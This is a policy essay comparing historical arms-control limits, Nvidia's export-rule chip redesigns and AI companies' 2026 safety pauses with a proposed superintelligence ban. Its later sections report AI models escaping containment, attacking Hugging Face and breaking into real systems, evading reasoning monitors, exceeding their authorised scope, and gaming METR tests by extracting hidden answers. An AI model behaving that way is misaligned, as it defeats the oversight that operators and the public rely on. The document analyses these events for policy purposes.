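The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. A leading AI company might make the same mistake if it lobbied to keep a precursor such as automated AI research legal because it expected to stay ahead.

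### The Vladivostok ceilings

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a framework for the next treaty. Each side could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and could fit 1,320 of them with MIRVs.

The overall ceiling was well above American plans. According to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, Kissinger told Ford that autumn that the American programme came to 1,976 launchers. Reaching even 2,200 would have meant keeping obsolete weapons or buying new ones, which he thought expensive and unnecessary. He saw no military value in the 200-launcher lead Brezhnev wanted, but he expected trouble at home if the treaty gave the Soviet Union a higher number, so he pressed for equality. The American ceiling then rose to match the Soviet one.

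The programme came much closer to the MIRV ceiling. It included 550 Minuteman III missiles on land and 736 Poseidon and Trident missiles at sea, for a total of 1,286 missiles with multiple warheads, 34 below the limit.

Critics complained that the ceilings constrained nobody. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, an analysis from the time, concluded that the accord would put "no substantial controls" on existing or planned weapons. General George Brown, America's most senior officer, gave the critics some support. He favoured building up American forces within the limits, according to *U.S. view of Vladivostok*, an NZPA news report from December 1974. Ford replied that the ceilings were lower than the forces American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build without an agreement.

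The two countries turned the framework into the SALT II treaty in 1979. The Senate never ratified it, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years. The figures they exchanged that year are a fair test of the critics' charge. The United States declared 2,283 delivery vehicles, including many old bombers in storage. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 and would have had to scrap some to comply. On MIRVed missiles, both countries were still well below the 1,320 limit five years after Vladivostok, so neither had rushed to build up to it. The United States passed that limit in 1986, after President Ronald Reagan had decided to stop observing the treaty.

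### Did the ceilings cause the build-up?

The Soviet Union seems to have built the missile force it had already planned. Podvig found that Soviet leaders decided on the shape of the force in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. They had about 6,450 in 1984. Work on the three main MIRVed missiles began in 1969 and 1970, before SALT I. Podvig thinks that internal factors, such as the cost of converting silos and the need to keep rival design bureaus happy, influenced the size of the force more than the treaties did.

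American forces also largely followed existing plans. The United States had stopped adding ICBMs before the 1972 freeze and had been testing MIRVs since 1968. It still had 656 submarine launch tubes in 1979, although SALT I allowed 710.

Kieninger argues that SALT I spurred the arms race and forced Nixon's government to spend more on strategic weapons. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the following decade and attributes this to the MIRV loophole. But the loophole could have let the build-up continue without causing it. Kieninger's case is stronger on the politics of the deal. According to the Pentagon history, American military chiefs supported the talks on condition that research on new weapons continued. Politicians could similarly win support for an AI ban by promising money for systems just below the limit.

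SALT II may have prevented a large Soviet buildup by prohibiting the addition of warheads to existing types of missile. Podvig reports that Soviet planners had earlier considered versions of their two main missiles with as many as 38 and 18 warheads instead of ten and six. Using those versions throughout the 1984 force would have added about 12,000 warheads. He cautions that the planners may have dropped the idea simply because it was impractical.

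On this evidence, countries under a high limit mostly did what they had already planned. The naval treaties seem to have drawn countries toward their limits more strongly, because each navy could infer from the maximum cruiser size what its rivals would build. If AI companies behave more like the nuclear planners, a high legal limit probably wouldn't speed them up.

### Banning only the largest tests

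Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, described the talks in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining. Soviet weapons officials first wanted a quota allowing one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. Timerbaev's delegation realised that this would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. A former aide to Kissinger told Timerbaev that the American military had asked for a single limit of 600 kilotons, that Kissinger cut this to 200, and that Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. Timerbaev was not in the room but thinks the story is probably reliable.

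The United States and the Soviet Union gave up fairly little by accepting the limit. According to Timerbaev, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States held seven tests above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union held 18, so the ban did cover tests that both had been conducting, but they had much less need for more of them. AI companies would be in the opposite position, since several of them are working towards superintelligence.

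The ban also started late. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* said the ban would apply only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. In the meantime, both countries tested above the coming limit. The Soviet Union's largest test of 1975 had a yield of about 1.3 megatons, nearly nine times the limit. The United States conducted several tests of hundreds of kilotons, two of them in the last three weeks before the ban took effect.

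After that, at least some tests came right up to the limit. In 1984 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests since the ban took effect had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. It is harder to tell how closely American tests clustered near the limit, because the US government has published most of their yields only as broad ranges, such as 20 to 150 kilotons.

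Countries could still deploy weapons too powerful to test legally. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government account, says the treaty ruled out testing weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range". But Podvig's data show that the Soviet R-36M2 missile, whose development began in 1983, entered service in 1988 with ten warheads of 800 kilotons each. By then, its designers could not legally have tested such a warhead at full yield. They may have used a design from before the ban or tested a weaker version. AI developers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, so legal work below a limit could teach them a good deal about how to build systems above it.

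### Fourteen years of argument about yields

The two governments monitored the limit mainly by recording seismic waves from a distance. An explosion in hard rock produces a stronger signal than an equal one in soft sediment, and the rock at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk carried signals better than the rock in Nevada. Seismologists who applied a formula based on Nevada tests would therefore overestimate Soviet yields.

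The error could be large, because seismic magnitude is logarithmic. As a rough rule, multiplying the yield by ten adds 0.75 to the magnitude. If local rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude and nobody corrects for it, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 375 kilotons.

Between 1976 and 1985 the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about possible breaches, and from 1978 the Soviet Union sent eight in return. Timerbaev says differences in geology explained many of the cases.

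The treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the exact yields of two past explosions in each area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the two governments were to exchange these data when they ratified the treaty, and the US Senate would not ratify a treaty that it thought nobody could verify. Both countries kept to the limit informally in the meantime.

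A joint experiment in 1988 helped break the deadlock. Each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, using instruments close enough to the explosion to record the speed of the shock wave. New protocols in June 1990 made such measurements part of the treaty, which finally entered into force that December. According to Timerbaev, the American test that Soviet scientists measured was supposed to stay within 150 kilotons but reached 180. His source is the scientist who led the Soviet side, so the figure is not independent.

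The negotiators also had to deal with explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union carried out 124 of these, for purposes such as digging underground gas stores and putting out burning gas wells. Timerbaev says that no one could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. A separate treaty in 1976 therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion, with foreign observers at the largest projects. The two sides agreed to count any explosion at a test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful.

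A law that exempted medical AI would have a similar problem, because a regulator could not learn from a developer's stated purpose what else a general-purpose model could do. Applying one limit to every purpose would avoid this problem, but medicine would lose any benefits that models above the limit might have brought.

### Partial and comprehensive test bans

The 1974 treaty was the second partial ban. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had first discussed banning all tests, but could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. Testing then continued underground on a large scale.

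Opponents of the 1974 limit on test yields feared that it would replace a comprehensive ban. They worried that leaders could claim progress while laboratories kept developing warheads, and that the treaty would make every test below its limit seem acceptable. Advocates of a training pause could reasonably worry that a superintelligence-only ban would have the same effect.

The timing gives this some support. The treaty committed both countries to keep underground tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating to end them all, according to PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by a network of parliamentarians. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until 1996. It is still not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so.

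But the smaller treaty probably did not cause the delay. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated on a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980, so the threshold had not ended efforts to reach one. They had also disagreed about verification long before the 1974 treaty. Timerbaev argues that the threshold treaties eventually helped, because they made the United States and the Soviet Union more open about their test sites, and the 1996 treaty adopted some of the threshold treaties' inspection methods. A superintelligence-only ban could help in the same way if it included inspections, which a legislature could later use to enforce a lower limit.

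### Treaties that cut existing forces

Two later agreements went much further than SALT. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Abolishing the whole class also made checking easier, because any missile an inspector found would be a violation.

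The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. Each had a little over 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so both had to cut about 40%, which they did by 2001. By limiting warheads as well as launchers, START I closed the main gap in SALT I. A smaller gap remained, because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

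These treaties show that arms control doesn't have to leave room for a build-up. Like the battleship treaty, they required both countries to give up weapons they already had. They also came when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly, so a lower number in 1972 would not necessarily have produced the same cuts. Among the AI proposals, the agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most like START. The INF Treaty resembles a ban on superintelligence in that it prohibited a whole class, but it covered missiles that both armies had already built and could describe exactly.

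### What was easier about nuclear weapons

Governments can count warheads and launchers, at least with inspectors on site. It was much harder to judge how well the weapons would work. In the late 1970s American intelligence estimated that new Soviet missiles had an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400 metres from their own flight tests. American intelligence also credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that, Podvig calculates, it only barely reached a decade later, in 1991. Fear of that ability helped to justify a large American build-up. Regulators could make a similar mistake with AI if they count a rival's chips correctly but misjudge what its models can do.

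Like the cruiser limit, the nuclear limits had no sudden danger just beyond them. Both countries could already destroy each other in 1972. More warheads made a war more destructive or somewhat more likely, but there was no known number beyond which one more warhead would by itself set off a catastrophe. Likewise, a 180-kiloton test was hardly more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one.

Finally, scientists could settle the argument about yields by setting off explosions of known size and comparing their instruments' readings. Nobody could calibrate a test for superintelligence this way without first building a superintelligence.

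## How companies behave at legal and self-imposed limits

A ban on superintelligence would mostly limit companies, unlike the naval and nuclear treaties, which limited governments. The closest commercial parallel is probably the American rules on which AI chips Nvidia can sell to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has redesigned its chips twice to stay within those rules.

### Nvidia's chips for China

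In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The performance score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips.

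Nvidia's A100 chip performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing speed, cut the data link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same to its newer chip, the H100. The version for China, the H800, scored more than three times the performance threshold but could still be sold there because its data link was slow enough.

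The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip needed no licence if its density was below 3.2 and its score was below 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a density of about 2.9 and a score of 2,368.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Its own figure | Time from the rule to the first public reports |
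|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data link of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 | One month |
| H800 | Data link of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 | Five months |
| H20 | Performance score of 2,400 | 2,368 | Three weeks |

The short times are slightly misleading, because American officials had told Nvidia in August 2022 roughly where the first limit would be, and Chinese customers got the H20 in quantity only in 2024. Still, the company moved faster than the regulator. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and it let sales resume that summer.

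The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it had more and faster memory and a full-speed data link. Those features matter a lot for running a finished model, and the 2023 rule did not limit them. The H800 was also good enough for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1.

Nvidia's behavior is evidence for the critics. The limit had the force of law, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, and Nvidia obeyed it while selling nearly everything it allowed. But Nvidia had already designed faster chips and was selling them elsewhere, so the rule didn't cause it to build anything more powerful than it otherwise would have. Nvidia could also get 1.3% below a threshold because engineers can switch off parts of a chip and calculate the result, whereas nobody knows how to train a model to fall short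 of superintelligence by such a precise margin.

### Firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured how companies cluster just below a legal limit most carefully in France. For many years, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

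*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms as much as a tax of about 2.3% on labour. The tax applies to the whole workforce, so for a firm with 50 employees it comes to 1.15 times one employee's pay. A firm that grows from 49 to 50 pays this on top of the new employee's wages, so the fiftieth employee has to be worth more than twice their pay.

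The French rules only hold back firms that would otherwise have had slightly more than 50 employees. A firm with good reasons to employ 500 people pays the extra cost, and the rules give a firm with 20 no reason to grow to 49. The cruiser limit, by contrast, seems to have encouraged navies to build bigger ships.

Some of the clustering may also come from inaccurate reporting. Firms report their own headcounts on tax returns, and French government statisticians found less clustering in social security records. A law that relied on AI companies to report their own training compute would have the same weakness.

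### Europe's 10²⁵ line

The European Union's AI Act sets a similar threshold for AI. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

There is little sign that developers size their training runs to stay below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Meta said it had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, the same month the EU published the Act. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about 40% and 50% of the threshold amount, which is too far below it to look like an attempt to stop just short.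 There are also simpler explanations for their lower compute, since DeepSeek was short of chips and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip.

A test like the French one would be difficult because companies rarely publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide any clustering. If clustering exists, it is more likely among companies that adapt other developers' models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally takes on a developer's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

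Even solid evidence that companies ignore the line would be weak evidence of how they would behave under a ban, because crossing the line brings only paperwork and some testing, which a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford.

### What AI companies promised

AI companies have also set limits for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outran its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" in similar circumstances, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Bernie Sanders's Senate office collected these promises on 3 September 2026 and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up.

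In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exempts Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when pausing would hurt a company most and when, in economists' race models, companies have the strongest incentive to skimp on safety.

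OpenAI's promise changed less obviously. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, let the company continue developing a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "high" or lower, the level below "critical". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model Critical based on what it can do, whatever the safeguards. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for that level. The newer rule is stricter because safeguards can no longer lower a model's rating, but looser because OpenAI can restart once it has written a standard and judged that it meets it.

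AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version "clearly better" than the old one. But it found that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a rival, but two companies with the same clause could still lower their standards in turn.

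### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI reached Critical, its highest threshold for cybersecurity, in the summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

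- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue.
- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
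- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed Astra at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released Astra.

The release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal designation. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might wrongly slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

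On a literal reading, OpenAI probably did not break its promise. Its framework required it to stop until it had specified adequate standards, and the company did stop part of its work while it wrote stricter ones. The framework never prohibited the release of a Critical model. *Path to Astra* describes safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI did not rely there on the clause about rivals.

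A stricter reader could still object that "halt further development" sounds like stopping everything, but some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, though its framework also calls for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will reach that level. In 2025 the company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when Astra was already close to the threshold or past it.

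The evidence behind the release was mixed. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach these forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

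But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI partly relies on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to, though OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly under instruction. Still, OpenAI released its first Critical model while one of its main safeguards was weakening.

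OpenAI released another two months later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The model had already helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI disclosed the critical ones to the software's maintainers along with proposed fixes, so this model may well make computers safer. But OpenAI was now releasing models, under tighter restrictions, at a level that had once looked like a place to stop.

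### Stops at a limit or responses to incidents

Companies stopped several times in 2026, and some of the stops were expensive. The Senate office's complaint that nobody had taken meaningful steps was therefore too harsh, at least about OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause both to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

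Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, presented the pause as a consequence of the escape. OpenAI insisted that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction. Both accounts could be partly right. The earliest stop came before the warning about Astra, so Astra can't have caused it. But on 7 August OpenAI paused more of its work on Astra, and gave the model's possible Critical status as the reason.

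The company says the new standards were very expensive and delayed its research, and it estimates that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If the company had only wanted good publicity, it could have found a less expensive way to get it.

OpenAI's September pause was more clearly a response to an incident. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety document OpenAI published in November. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which would also make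 it a response to an incident.

OpenAI spent some of the following weeks attacking its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company set its strongest models to look for ways out. They found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. OpenAI says it then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

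Anthropic's summer stops also followed an incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had recently discovered that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company stopping because of a test. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customer had been harmed, and the release would presumably have earned money. But OpenAI was already dealing with the September escape, so it may have been unusually cautious that week. The test also measured the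 model's behaviour rather than its capability, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require companies to give up a model that was too capable even if it behaved perfectly.

Anthropic made the strongest claim to have stopped voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay in an essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. In the main passage, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably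 it acts as people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. In October, the prospectus for its stock market listing had included a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. By late November, after the listing, the same delay was being presented as evidence of leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

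The prospectus helps Anthropic's case more than it hurts it. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. Amodei had also said in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, after dropping its formal pledge, Anthropic gave up more than just six weeks of pretraining. Written thresholds seem to be a poor guide to what these companies do, since they can be either more or less cautious than the thresholds require.

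On this record, most of the stops were responses to incidents. Stopping after an incident can be reasonable, since an escape gives new information about how dangerous a model might be. In the earlier economic example, a company that advanced in small steps stopped before the legal limit because it learned as it went. But stopping after incidents works only if a small accident comes before the large one. The training pauses of known length lasted only 11 days to about six weeks, and in each case the company intended to go on to more capable models.

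### From voluntary limits to a criminal ban

The pauses show that companies can stop large training runs when they decide to. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. It acts on the computers that run the models, so each project doesn't need its own off switch. According to a TechSpot headline, OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which may be why the company wanted a better one. A government that ordered a halt could use the same system.

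How companies behave at self-imposed limits is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a criminal law. A company that sets its own limit also decides whether it has reached that limit, and can rewrite it beforehand, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, people who violated or tried to get around the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Executives who would revise a policy to keep up with a rival might not risk those penalties. Nvidia, which obeyed a hard legal limit, is a better guide to the effect of one.

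A law could also remove one of the companies' main reasons not to stop. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Companies would therefore probably accept more caution under a rule that bound them all than they show voluntarily.

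Some AI companies are now asking for common rules. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, according to Tech Trenches. For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety research. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety techniques improve. This differs greatly from the 2025 Statement, because OpenAI assumes that companies will build superintelligence and wants to limit how capable it becomes. OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

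Outsiders can check very little of this so far. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion.

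These arrangements would matter even under a ban on superintelligence alone. Astra is not a superintelligence, so such a ban would have left companies to decide on its release and on every training pause of 2026.

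## Whether measurement can show the danger point in time

A regulator could take such decisions away from companies only if it could tell how capable a model was early enough to stop the next one. If the limit were superintelligence, the regulator would have to judge how close a legal model was to a level that no model had reached. Several organisations already measure frontier models, and their results from 2026 are a reasonable guide to how well a regulator could measure them.

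### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, publishes probably the most influential measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

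1. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages their successful times.
2. The AI model attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

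A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI abilities also vary greatly between types of task. Even within software, the horizon is an average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time at another third.

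The horizon has grown fairly regularly, which is the best reason to think that a regulator could tell in advance when models will reach a limit. From 2019 it doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. The measure also seems fairly robust for older models. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of them with a new set of tasks, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. Growing from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one would take about 13 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and about 23 months if it doubled every seven.

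### Readings at the edge of the test

Measurements become unreliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a regulator would care about. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in a test, its results can't show how much longer a task it could complete.

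A month later, METR (2026) got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated on many tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR counted them:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

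METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual method lowers a model's score for cheating, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest programming. But breaking into the test environment takes some hacking skill, so the method lowers the score of a model for showing an ability that ControlAI's draft bill treats as a precursor.

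METR also can't measure every model. In early September its chart still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A regulator with more staff and a legal right to test models could fill those gaps fairly easily.

METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its test, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The longer tasks should make it easier to measure a model like Mythos Preview, but there is no automatic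 way to score good judgement, so a regulator would have to rely on experts who might disagree.

### Sudden jumps and steady averages

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test software. A regulator relying on this test for warning would have had very little time to react.

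The underlying ability may have grown more smoothly than the score. A model with only four of the five skills a task needs will fail, and learning the fifth can raise its score sharply. Developers could also target the test's particular demands once it was public.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose much more steadily than ARC-AGI-3 scores. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. On this measure, progress was only a little faster than usual in the months when ARC-AGI-3 scores soared.

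A regulator could use the index to plan ahead, but because the index is an average, it can hide the change that matters most. If a model became much better at designing pathogens and no better at anything else, its score would hardly move. A deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that a one-point gain on an AI capability scale, unlike a one-degree rise in Celsius, doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement. Steady growth in scores therefore doesn't show that models are approaching superintelligence at a steady rate, and nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get.

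### Models that recognise a test

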